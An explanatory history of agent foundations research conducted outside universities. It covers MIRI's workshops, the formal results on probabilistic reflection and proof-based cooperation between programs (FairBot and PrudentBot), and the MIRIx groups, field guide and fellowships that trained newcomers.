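# How agent foundations research was kept going outside universities: workshops, forums, grants and conferences

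## What agent foundations is, and what a university department would have supplied

Agent foundations is conceptual and formal research on agency, reasoning and decision-making. Researchers in the field want to understand how to align AI, or make an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. They work with definitions, proofs and small invented examples, and rarely with running systems. Since 2012 they have worked largely outside universities, at the Berkeley nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in online forums, and on individual grants.

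MIRI published its research agenda in December 2014 and later added the words "Agent Foundations" to the title. According to a July 2016 note in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute was about to start another research programme in parallel and wanted to tell the two apart. The term has since widened. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott (2023) use it for any conceptual or formal work towards understanding agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment, and treat MIRI's older style, which draws on logic and decision theory, as one part of it.

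Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue for beginning with theory on the grounds that testing cannot justify confidence in a system smarter than its designers, because the system may find strategies that no test anticipated. Designers also need an exact statement of the problem the system is meant to solve, and they can work on that statement before any such system exists. Soares and Fallenstein use chess as a comparison. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can build the whole tree, but a programmer who understands the idea can say what a practical shortcut is meant to approximate. Agent foundations researchers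 want a comparable description for agents in general.

### The main problems

A decision theory is a rule for choosing the best of an agent's available actions, given its preferences and beliefs. The usual method is to work out what would happen if the agent took each action, and to pick the one with the best expected result. It is unclear how to do this when others can predict the agent. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a deterministic program playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In that game each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed, because neither program can physically affect the other, and so leads to defection. But the two programs are bound to make the same move, so they do better if they cooperate. A satisfactory theory would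 need a rule for what else changes when one imagines a program giving an output that it does not in fact give. Soares and Fallenstein had no general rule, and the problem is harder if the opponent runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or matches the original only 98 per cent of the time.

Logical uncertainty is doubt about things that already follow from what one knows, such as the truth of an unproved conjecture in mathematics. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent it, because the theory assumes a reasoner who sees every logical consequence of every hypothesis. Suppose a ball is dropped into a box that has two exits and an elaborate chain of ramps and levers inside. Someone may know the whole mechanism and still not know where the ball will emerge, because working it through takes too long. The problem is to determine how strongly that person should believe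 in each outcome in the meantime. The standard answer in the literature spreads probability over all complete and consistent theories, meaning every way of settling every sentence without contradiction. No reasoner with limited time can do this exactly. Soares and Fallenstein also report that no computation can even approximate one desirable choice of starting probabilities.

An agent that rewrites its own code or builds a successor must decide whether to trust something more capable than itself. Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict a mind smarter than one's own. The agent cannot compute in advance what its successor would do in every case, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to rely on a general argument, and the natural one is that the successor reasons as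 the agent does and the agent's reasoning is sound, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. This argument fails in formal logic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that trusts only what it can prove cannot trust the reasoning of a successor that uses the same system. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

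*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces these difficulties to a single fact, that a real agent is part of the world it models. The paper contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, acts on it only through the controller, and never needs to think about himself. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it in her mind, and her own choices are part of what she has to model. Existing theory describes agents like Alexei. The best-known ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every environment a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself, so AIXI never appears in the environments it considers.

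Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how self-knowledge can affect an agent. An agent that knows its own program and cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Its program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. One statement of this form, S, is "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

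1. Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.
2. S is then true. The agent does get 5, and the clause about the ten holds trivially, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true.
3. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent can prove this much.
4. Löb's theorem states that a system which can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. A proof of S therefore exists, the agent finds it, and it takes the five.

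Using probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. An agent that is certain it will not take the ten gives that action probability zero, so it must divide zero by zero to calculate the action's expected value.

### Why no discipline took the work in

Each of these problems is related to earlier academic work. Philosophers have written about decisions since Pascal, economists have game theory, and logicians and computer scientists have long studied proof, computation and the probability of sentences. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, wrote that he had found earlier related work for every open problem that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had described. He added that many of the problems could be given to a logician or an economist without mentioning AI.

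The disciplines differ, however, in what they reward. A philosopher of decision earns a reputation by defending a principle against rival principles and counterexamples, and need not supply a procedure that a machine could follow. An economist wants a model that explains how people or institutions behave, and can usually assume players who notice every logical consequence. Computer scientists publish algorithms, bounds and measured improvements. None of these disciplines rewards a half-finished definition of what would happen if a program returned something else. Muehlhauser saw this affect the choice of topics, because people who write for a mathematics journal pick different parts of a problem from people who want to make AI safe, and can work on related questions all day without producing anything useful for AI safety.

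MIRI's own choices account for some of the gap. Soares and Fallenstein limited their agenda to uncrowded topics that "normal" AI research might never settle. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, mainly because an active community was already studying it. Since they selected for problems that few others were working on, their list is weak evidence that universities had rejected the subject.

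Method is a harder obstacle to overcome. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the work as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. He wants to understand a real phenomenon, powerful agents, almost entirely through mathematics. He cannot think of an experiment that would help, since such agents do not yet exist and, in his view, present AI models do not display what he is studying. He cites the precedent of Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without experiments. One reader objected that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that computation may be unusual in having a neat theory. The reader added that ideas can be tested on humans and current AI models, and that there is little reason to trust a theory about the first dangerous system if it applies to neither. Another reader cited Einstein's thought experiments and information theory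 as successes of theorizing without experiments. The critic replied that experiments had refined those ideas and eliminated their rivals.

The critic's demand for some contact with existing agents is hard to dismiss, but the exchange also shows why agent foundations papers would be difficult to referee. Their central claim is often that a definition captures the right thing. A referee can't settle that by asking whether a theorem is correct and deep, as a mathematician would, or whether the data support a claim, as an empirical scientist would. In the 2023 dialogue, Gietelink Oldenziel described a practical form of the same difficulty, saying that academics take up a problem when they find it tractable, interesting and open to the methods they have spent years acquiring. Members of the field still disagree about whether it should change to suit them.

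### What a department supplies

A researcher whose subject does have a department gets at least seven things from it.

- A salary. Doctoral students live on stipends or teaching, and professors on regular pay. Tenure, a post that the university can end only for grave cause, lets its holder spend years on a question that may come to nothing.
- Training. Students take courses, and then a supervisor helps them find a first problem of manageable size and reads their drafts for several years.
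- Colleagues. People with neighbouring interests work along the same corridor, attend the same weekly seminar and find mistakes early.
- A place to publish. Journals and conference proceedings give a result a fixed form and a date, and libraries and indexes keep it findable.
- Expert judgement. Referees examine papers, a thesis committee examines the student, and hiring and tenure committees ask specialists elsewhere for written opinions.
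- A credential. A doctorate tells employers and funders who cannot assess the work that competent people have assessed it.
- Continuity across generations. When a professor retires the department usually hires another, while courses, textbooks and former students carry the subject on.

In a university these come together. One supervisor may teach a student, judge the thesis, make introductions and write the letter that secures a first job. People outside universities have to find each of these separately, and some are scarcer than others. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists having senior researchers to guide junior ones as a big advantage of academic work. A commenter doubted that those senior researchers would have much to teach about safety research. Both can be right, because a supervisor in logic can teach a student how to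 prove things without knowing which things an alignment researcher needs to prove.

Departments also require work other than research. Muehlhauser complained that universities load some of their best researchers with teaching, grant writing and administrative service, and he listed freedom from these duties as one advantage of an independent institute.

### MIRI and its turn to research

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded that institute in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it ran a public conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, and in 2009 Yudkowsky set up LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI. The institute spent most of its effort on outreach in these years. In December 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University and, as MIRI (2013) explained,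 agreed to change its own name to avoid public confusion between the two organisations. It became MIRI in January 2013.

The new name came with a more important change of direction. In a strategy statement of April 2013, MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less outreach and shift to mathematical research. Centres at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do outreach on AI risk with a prestige that MIRI could not match. Mathematics seemed a way to get academics' attention without first persuading them of the danger, because a mathematician with the right background can quickly grasp a clearly stated problem and may enjoy it without thinking it socially important. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on one draft within hours of its posting. That line of work had come out of a four-person workshop in November 2012, and MIRI planned more such workshops.

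So MIRI hoped to interest academics while doing without their institutions. This only partly worked in the first year. At the end of 2013 Muehlhauser reported that the top researchers he approached complained most often that the work was not formal enough, or not clear enough, to be worth the effort of reading. MIRI then had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them. According to Arbital's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute came to fill a niche by supporting technically able people from outside academia and basic research that might not soon lead to publications. Its office was near the University of California's Berkeley campus, but it was not directly affiliated with the university.

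Over the following years MIRI and others put together replacements for much of what a department does:

- 2012: MIRI holds its first research workshop.
- 2014: MIRI plans to hire two workshop participants as researchers, and starts MIRIx, a programme that pays the expenses of local study and research groups.
- 2015: MIRI opens the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to the public, after several months of private use.
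- 2018: The Alignment Forum opens, a site where vetted members publish and discuss alignment research; their posts also appear on LessWrong.
- 2024: MIRI's agent foundations team and the MIRIx programme both end. ILIAD, a yearly conference on the mathematics of alignment, meets for the first time in Berkeley.
- 2026: News comes that the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-financed source of small grants, many of them to individuals, will close.

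## MIRI's research workshops, 2012 to 2018

The research workshops came first. MIRI brought a few mathematicians, programmers and philosophers together, almost always in Berkeley, to work on its open problems for one day to three weeks. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 27 meetings from November 2012 to July 2018.

| Series | Meetings | Dates | Length of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Probability, and Reflection | 9 | November 2012 to November 2016 | 3 days to 3 weeks |
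| Introductory workshops on topics from MIRI's agenda | 6 | May to August 2015 | 3 days |
| Self-reference, type theory and formal verification | 1 | April 2016 | 3 days |
| Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI | 4 | May and June 2016 | 1 or 2 days |
| Machine learning and AI safety | 4 | August 2016 to April 2017 | 2 or 3 days |
| Agent foundations and AI safety | 1 | March 2017 | 2 days |
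| Approaches in AI alignment | 2 | November 2017 and July 2018 | 2 or 3 days |

MIRI names the participants of 23 of these meetings, but lists only the participants' institutions for the colloquium series. Twenty-one of the 23 meetings had 8 to 13 participants. The other two were the original workshop of November 2012, with four, and a machine learning workshop in April 2017, with 17.

### How a workshop ran

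MIRI chose the participants, though people it didn't know could apply. MIRI (2013) announced its September 2013 workshop two months ahead, naming eleven people who had already confirmed and asking others with a strong mathematics background to apply. It encouraged them to apply even if they couldn't make the dates, because it told applicants about future workshops long before announcing them publicly. MIRI (2014) gave all nine places at the May 2014 workshop to people who had attended earlier ones.

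Yudkowsky was the only participant from MIRI at each of the first seven workshops. Most of the 34 other participants worked or studied at Google, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, Princeton and similar places, and three were independent. A workshop gave MIRI a week of their time without requiring them to leave their positions. Twenty-three of the 34 appear in at least one further entry on the list, so they evidently found the meetings worth attending again.

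Each workshop had a broad theme, and participants usually worked on several problems at once. The longest took place in April 2013. MIRI (2013) planned it in two parts, with twelve people for nine days and then the original four alone for thirteen more. They improved a result from the previous workshop, worked on cooperation between programs, and developed an approach by Benya Fallenstein to the problem of an agent that must trust its successor. At the September 2013 workshop on decision theory, participants listed "well-posed problems", invented new test cases, and made some progress on formalising updateless decision theory, a proposal that an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before seeing any evidence.

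Outsiders sometimes hosted a workshop or lectured at one. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, hosted the week-long workshop of November 2013, the only one on the list held outside Berkeley. A month later, the logician Nik Weaver attended the first day of the next workshop. According to MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), he gave a tutorial on his paper responding to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work on agents that build successors.

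### November 2012: probability in place of truth

The four people at the original workshop were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz of Google. They wanted to get around the Löbian obstacle, which stops an agent from trusting a successor that reasons by the same formal rules. Their result concerned a related barrier, which is that a language cannot define its own truth.

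Suppose a language had a predicate True such that True('φ') holds exactly when the sentence φ holds. Here 'φ' is a number that encodes φ, which allows sentences in the language to refer to φ. Any language with enough arithmetic can form a sentence G equivalent to True('¬G'), where ¬ means "not". In effect, G means that G is false. But True('¬G') holds exactly when ¬G does, so G would be true exactly when it was false. In 1936 the logician Alfred Tarski published the general theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate.

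Logicians usually respond by defining truth for a language in a richer language above it, or by letting sentences such as G be neither true nor false. The workshop's participants were dissatisfied with leaving sentences undefined. In the excerpt from their paper in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they object that there is no limit to how many sentences end up undefined, and that many of them matter to anyone interested in self-reference.

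They assigned every sentence a probability instead. Soares (2013), in *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, explains the construction. It starts with a function P that works like a weighted survey of possible worlds, in which P(φ) is the share of worlds where φ holds. Contradictions get probability 0 and tautologies get 1. One then adds a symbol to the language, also written P, so that sentences can mention these probabilities. Ideally the symbol would describe the function exactly. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, one would have:

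a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

The probability of φ lies between a and b exactly when the reasoner is certain that it does. No such P exists, because the condition leads to a contradiction for a sentence G that is equivalent to P('G') < 1, or "I am not certain of G".

- If P(G) is less than 1, the reasoner is certain that it is less than 1. That is what G asserts, so P(G) is 1 after all.
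- If P(G) is 1, the reasoner is certain of G, and therefore certain that P('G') is less than 1. Read from right to left, the formula then makes P(G) less than 1.

The reflection principle from the workshop keeps only the direction from left to right:

a < P(φ) < b implies P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

A reasoner that satisfies the reflection principle knows its own probabilities to any degree of precision, but never exactly. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%."

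1. Suppose the reasoner gives the sentence a probability above 0.3. By the reflection principle it is certain of this, so it is certain that the sentence is false and must give it probability 0. That is a contradiction.
2. Suppose the probability is below 0.3. The reasoner is certain of this too, so it is certain that the sentence is true and must give it probability 1, which is again a contradiction.
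3. The probability is therefore exactly 0.3. A reasoner that knew this exactly would see that the sentence is false and drop the probability to 0. Under the weaker principle it knows only that the figure lies within any margin of 0.3, however small. It can hold that there is a 30 per cent chance that the figure is a hair under 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance that it is a hair over, and no contradiction follows.

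The proof must still show that some P satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. It pairs each candidate P with the set of probability functions that assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form a < P('φ') < b. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard result in topology, guarantees that at least one candidate belongs to its own set, which means it assigns probability 1 to these true statements about itself. Tarski's theorem still holds, but it rules out only a language that describes itself with perfect precision, and a language can describe its own probabilities to within an infinitely small error.

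A fixed-point theorem shows that P exists but gives no way to compute it, and Yudkowsky said nobody had yet worked out whether an agent could use P to get past the Löbian obstacle. Soares adds that the reasoner cannot be certain of its own reliability in general, because assigning probability 1 to the claim that it satisfies the reflection principle for all sentences leads to a contradiction.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post found further problems. One noticed that the main theorem, as printed, covered only sentences that do not mention P. That version was trivial, because a function that gave every sentence a probability of 0 or 1 would satisfy it. The proof established the intended theorem, and the mistake was a missing mark in the statement. Another reader tried a variant of the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a sure 5 or a gamble that pays 10 unless some sentence G is true.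 G has a probability of 0.1, so the gamble is worth 9 on average. But the agent is all but certain that it will not gamble, and the reflection principle does not constrain what it believes about the case where it does. It may think that G would probably be true in that case, and so take the 5. Someone who had met similar difficulties replied that the principle was "too weak to have much teeth" for agents of this kind. The workshop's result was interesting as logic but did not solve the problem about agents.

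Yudkowsky's account shows why the participants needed a week together. Christiano arrived with the idea of using a fixed-point theorem to find consistent probabilities. The four spent the week proving that one version after another could not work, or would not help an AI that modifies itself. They reached a version that looked promising a day after the workshop was due to end. Yudkowsky thought they would have stopped at the impossibility results if their goal had not been to build a trustworthy agent.

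The draft also drew some of the attention from mathematicians that MIRI had hoped for. John Baez, a mathematician at UC Riverside, wrote about it online and attended the December 2013 workshop. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* records that Christiano presented the approach in a logic series at Harvard.

### April 2013: programs that cooperate by proof

The workshop of April 2013 returned to the prisoner's dilemma between computer programs, in which each program receives the other's source code and then either cooperates or defects. Economists had known since the 1980s of a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. No opponent can exploit it, but Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other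 defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if both programs did this, the simulations would never end.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used proof instead of simulation. Its program FairBot looks for a proof in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

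It is less clear what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and at first sight they might both cooperate or both defect. Löb's theorem, familiar from the five-and-ten problem, settles the question. Write □φ for the statement that Peano Arithmetic contains a proof of φ. In this notation the theorem is:

If Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then Peano Arithmetic proves φ.

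The formula □φ → φ expresses a seemingly modest trust that if φ has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can prove this only for sentences that it already proves. This limit is the source of the Löbian obstacle, but the same theorem also lets two FairBots cooperate with each other.

Call the programs FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. Peano Arithmetic proves each of these lines:

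1. □A → B, and □B → A. This is just how the programs work. If there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates, FairBot 2 finds it and cooperates, and the same is true the other way round.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1. If both proofs exist, both programs cooperate.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof that both programs cooperate contains a proof about each of them.
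4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. Line 4 has the form □φ → φ, with "A and B" in place of φ, so Löb's theorem applies.

There is therefore a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program finds the half showing that the other cooperates, so it cooperates too. Mutual defection does not occur because each program searches for a proof of cooperation and defects only if it finds none.

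The argument depends on what the programs do, not on how their code is written. Two FairBots therefore still cooperate if they use different programming languages, different encodings or, within limits, different axioms. Soares and Fallenstein later gave an opponent written in another language as a hard case for decision theory. FairBot handles that case in this game, but it does not provide the general rule they wanted for working out what else would change if a program gave a different output.

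FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and gain more. Barasz and colleagues therefore built a second program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against a program that always defects. A program that cooperates with everyone fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no opponent can exploit it.

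For the second condition, PrudentBot has to use stronger axioms, Peano Arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against the constant defector because there is no proof that the defector will cooperate. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that the defector will cooperate, so we can be sure there is no such proof only if we assume consistency. By Gödel's theorem, Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If PrudentBot used plain Peano Arithmetic for both conditions, it could not cooperate with itself.

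Barasz and colleagues could not find a satisfactory sense in which any program of this type is the best one, and several natural definitions failed. Their programs search through an unlimited supply of proofs, which no real computer could do. They argued that a program that stops at some large maximum proof length would behave the same way, because there are versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch, who had been a guest at the April workshop, later worked out such a version in detail. His paper appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, according to the bibliography of *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Researchers still use the FairBot argument. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives it for agents that choose their behaviour after reading each other's programs.

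All six of the paper's authors had attended the April workshop, and Yudkowsky was the only one from MIRI. The central idea was older than the workshop. Barasz and colleagues credit the proof that two FairBots cooperate to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, a Google employee who did not attend a workshop until September. MIRI describes the April result as an improvement on earlier work by another guest, Patrick LaVictoire. Christiano had likewise brought his idea with him in November. In both cases the workshop gave someone with a half-formed idea several capable people who would spend days attacking and extending it. A doctoral student might hope for the same from a good research group, but an independent theorist would find it hard to get anywhere else.

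### Getting results written down

The participants found it harder to write up their results than to get them. In its list of workshops, MIRI described at least one result from each of the April, July and September 2013 workshops as "still being written up", and it never revised the wording. The four participants in the November 2012 workshop had a draft ready after about four months.

The main result of the July 2013 workshop took much longer to publish. It concerned a reasoner who learns mathematics from examples. Some statements claim that every number passes a test that one could carry out, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It seems reasonable to become more confident in such a statement as more cases pass, until its probability approaches 1. The participants proved that a reasoner who does this for all true statements of this kind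 may let the probability of other true statements fall to zero. These other statements claim that for every number there is another number with some property. The twin prime conjecture, for example, claims that beyond every number there is another pair of primes that differ by 2. Will Sawin of Princeton and Abram Demski of the University of Southern California wrote a technical report on the theorem, which MIRI (2014) released in December 2014, 17 months after the workshop.

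In *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013), Fallenstein explained that earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts. So the participants in the December 2013 workshop set aside part of it and the days afterward to write short, rough reports while the material was fresh. They produced seven, including three by Fallenstein and one by Nate Soares, then a Google employee attending his first workshop.

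The speed had a drawback, as the discussion of Jeremy Hahn's report on induction in mathematics shows. Suppose we learn that exactly 90 per cent of the numbers up to some huge limit have a property Q. We would then expect any particular number in that range to have Q with probability 0.9. The best earlier proposal, by Demski, seemed to give some numbers a probability of about 0.5. It builds a complete theory by picking sentences at random and keeping those consistent with the sentences already chosen. Numbers with short descriptions tend to come up early, when the 90 per cent rule does not yet rule anything out, so such a number has Q about half the time.

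A reader objected that the report had applied the evidence wrongly, and gave a small example in which exactly one of the statements a, b and c is true. If one lists all the combinations and discards those that break this rule, a has a probability of one third. If one first tosses a coin for a and then makes the others fit, a has a probability of one half. The reader thought the report had made the second calculation and blamed the result on Demski's proposal. The report's author replied that there might well be something wrong with the write-up, "given how rushed I was writing it", and offered a different example to show that the underlying worry was real. Another reader found the new example clarifying but was still unsure how serious the problem was.

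This criticism was useful and arrived within days, whereas a journal's referees might have taken months. But it was all in a comment thread, so someone who read only the report would not learn that readers had disputed it. There was also no editor to require a corrected version.

A week was also too short for much of the work. MIRI noted that several of the December results built on research done by Christiano, Fallenstein and others between workshops. The guests had to fit this research around their other jobs unless MIRI could pay them.

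### From guest to staff

MIRI hired many of them over the next few years. Its list gives each participant's affiliation at the time of the workshop, so readers can see which guests later became employees. The last column below shows the first workshop at which MIRI listed the person's affiliation as MIRI, which may be well after they were hired.

| Researcher | First workshop, and affiliation then | Workshops as a guest | First workshop as MIRI staff |
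|---|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | April 2013, University of Bristol | 5 | May 2015 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | April 2013, University of Wisconsin | 3 | May 2015 |
| Jessica Taylor | April 2013, Stanford | 1 | August 2016 |
| Abram Demski | July 2013, University of Southern California | 3 | November 2017 |
| Nate Soares | December 2013, Google | 2 | May 2015 |
| Scott Garrabrant | May 2015, UCLA | 1 | August 2016 |
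| Sam Eisenstat | May 2015, Twitter | 4 | November 2017 |

Andrew Critch followed the same route, attending as a guest from UC Berkeley in April 2013 and joining the staff by August 2016. Soares rose furthest and became executive director in 2015, less than two years after his first workshop, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

MIRI could not easily choose staff the way a university would, because there were few outside specialists to consult and most candidates had published little or nothing on its problems. A workshop let its researchers spend a week at a whiteboard with someone and see how that person worked on an unsolved problem. It also let guests find out whether they liked the work. Fallenstein visited five times, which made for a much longer trial than a job interview.

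The workshops were not the only route to MIRI, and some guests had shown their ability before they attended. Soares, for example, had already published his long explanation of the reflection paper online. Most guests did not end up at MIRI. Of the 34 at the first seven workshops, six later appear on the list as staff.

The workshops had started as a way to reach people outside MIRI, but by August 2016 the balance had reversed and staff outnumbered guests. At the eighth workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection that month, seven of the nine attendees were from MIRI, and all of those seven except Yudkowsky had first come as guests. The two visitors, Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, were both from UC Berkeley, and both appear as MIRI staff the following year.

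### Shorter workshops and the last entry

As MIRI's staff grew, the workshops became shorter. The seven up to May 2014 ran for 67 days in total, while the next twenty ran for only 52, with none longer than three days. MIRI probably had less need to bring people together for weeks once several researchers on its staff could work on the problems all year.

At each of the six introductory workshops of 2015, four MIRI researchers met with five to seven guests for three days to discuss a single topic from the institute's agenda. Three dealt with decision theory, two with logical uncertainty and one with Vingean reflection. Forty different guests came, and 35 of them had not been to any earlier workshop on the list. They worked or studied at places including Oxford, the Perimeter Institute for theoretical physics, Ericsson and the Israel Defense Forces. MIRI writes that participants "began projects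 and collaborations", and for most of the workshops it points to short posts about those projects.

This was a good way to introduce people to the field, but three days is too short for the sustained work that produced the reflection principle in November 2012. A guest who returned to a job in another city would have had to continue alone. Ten of the forty came back for a later workshop. MIRI also supported newcomers through MIRIx groups and summer schools, which gave them more time.

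From 2016 the workshops also covered topics outside agent foundations. The Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI drew people from universities, IBM Research and Google Research to four workshops in three weeks. The topics were transparency, robustness to errors, how to specify an AI system's goals, and agents that interact with one another. Four more workshops, between August 2016 and April 2017, were for researchers with a background in machine learning. Participants looked for safety problems that people could study in existing systems. The *Artificial Intelligence Journal* helped pay for the last of these, which was the largest workshop with a published list of participants.

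In March 2017, MIRI held one more introductory workshop on agent foundations, for technically trained people who had not worked with it much. That November, ten researchers compared the agent foundations agenda with the alignment approach of Christiano, who was by then at OpenAI. Four of the ten were MIRI staff, and all four had first attended MIRI workshops as guests.

The last entry on the page is for a weekend in July 2018. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley (CHAI, 2018) describes it as a meeting of research interns from CHAI and MIRI to discuss conceptual foundations and open problems. Thirteen people took part, seven of them from MIRI. The page does not explain why the entries stop, and a public list might not include private meetings.

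## Training newcomers: MIRIx groups, summer schools and intensive courses

The MIRI workshops brought in people who could already do research, and most guests stayed only a few days. Beginners needed somewhere to learn over months, and for those far from Berkeley, the first such place was a local group.

### MIRIx

Scott Garrabrant and a few others wanted to run their own events like MIRI's, and called them something like "mini MIRI workshops". MIRI asked them to stop using the name because it implied that MIRI was in charge, and suggested "MIRIx" instead, after TEDx, the talks that local volunteers organise under licence from TED. In May 2014, MIRI launched MIRIx as a programme, offering to fund mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers who organised their own workshops (MIRI 2014).

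MIRI asked very little of MIRIx groups. A workshop could be a few friends reading MIRI papers, scribbling on whiteboards and going out to dinner, or several days of work on one approach to one problem. MIRI reimbursed the organisers' expenses and sent them advice. It sometimes offered to have a researcher join the first meeting, in person or over Skype, to give tutorials and answer questions. MIRI wanted to get more people thinking about AI safety, and to find guests for its main workshops and people to hire. Garrabrant became a workshop guest and then an employee.

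MIRI discontinued the MIRIx programme in 2024. Its last list has 15 groups in ten countries, including groups in Los Angeles, Oxford, Tel Aviv, Canberra, Zagreb and Kagoshima. Twelve of the 15 had a single contact person, so a group could easily lapse if that person moved or lost interest. In 2019 MIRI named three groups that were becoming more active. Seattle was restarting, Vancouver was looking for members, and a group at UC Irvine, which is not on the last list, was just beginning.

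The MIRIx programme's effect on newcomers is mostly undocumented. MIRI's page lists contacts for the groups but no papers or results. Tom Everitt, the Canberra contact, and Vanessa Kosoy, one of two for Tel Aviv, both became alignment researchers, but that does not show what happened at their meetings. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) published a short report on one MIRIx workshop in Oxford, saying it produced ideas for technical research, comments on existing topics, and new considerations for setting the agenda. The eight attendees FHI named included Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Paul Christiano, who were not newcomers.

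### The Field Guide

In early 2019 MIRI's research team wrote the *Alignment Research Field Guide* to advise these groups. The guide compares the alignment problem to a solid iron cube, one metre on each side. About 150 people together could lift it, but only about ten can stand around it. MIRI wanted the groups to give the problem more "surface area", and did not want to become the authority on how people should think about it.

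The guide sets out a procedure that a group can try in an afternoon:

1. List questions about things you don't know how to do or find confusing. If nobody has any, assume that you can solve the whole problem, and describe the solution until you get stuck.
2. Choose the question that interests you most. A group of more than three should consider splitting up.
3. Write down everything that might be relevant, true or not, and then revise it until each claim is definite enough to be true or false.
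4. Look for the simplest case that still confuses you and work through it.
5. If you reach a mathematical result, or even a precise mathematical question, write it up properly.

MIRI advised founders to start with one or two partners and then invite three to six more people, since a large group finds it hard to agree on a direction. It suggested that members elect a president, who may do little but can decide what happens next. It also recommended that two people do most of the talking in discussions. One tries to convey an idea, and the other restates it, tries to formalize it, and holds back criticism until the idea is clear. MIRI also advised groups to spend generously on food and to be willing to turn people away.

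MIRI told newcomers not to think of research as studying first and contributing later, because nobody can tell in advance how much background is enough, and a beginner can go on preparing indefinitely. It recommended that groups spend less than half of their meetings, and ideally less than a third, on existing material.

This is sensible advice for a timid student with a good supervisor, who can point out that someone proved the result decades ago or that the proof contains an error. The members of a MIRIx group could catch one another's mistakes, but if none of them knew the literature, they couldn't tell when they were repeating it. The guide was still popular, and a later reviewer on LessWrong thought it was better than anything else they had read on discovering new ideas together.

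### Fellowships

Newcomers learn slowly when they meet for only an afternoon every week or two. MIRI's summer fellows programmes and the Human-Aligned AI Summer School, which the guide cites as an example for ambitious groups, offered more concentrated teaching. In the 2020s newcomers could also apply to longer fellowships with mentors, the best known being PIBBSS and MATS.

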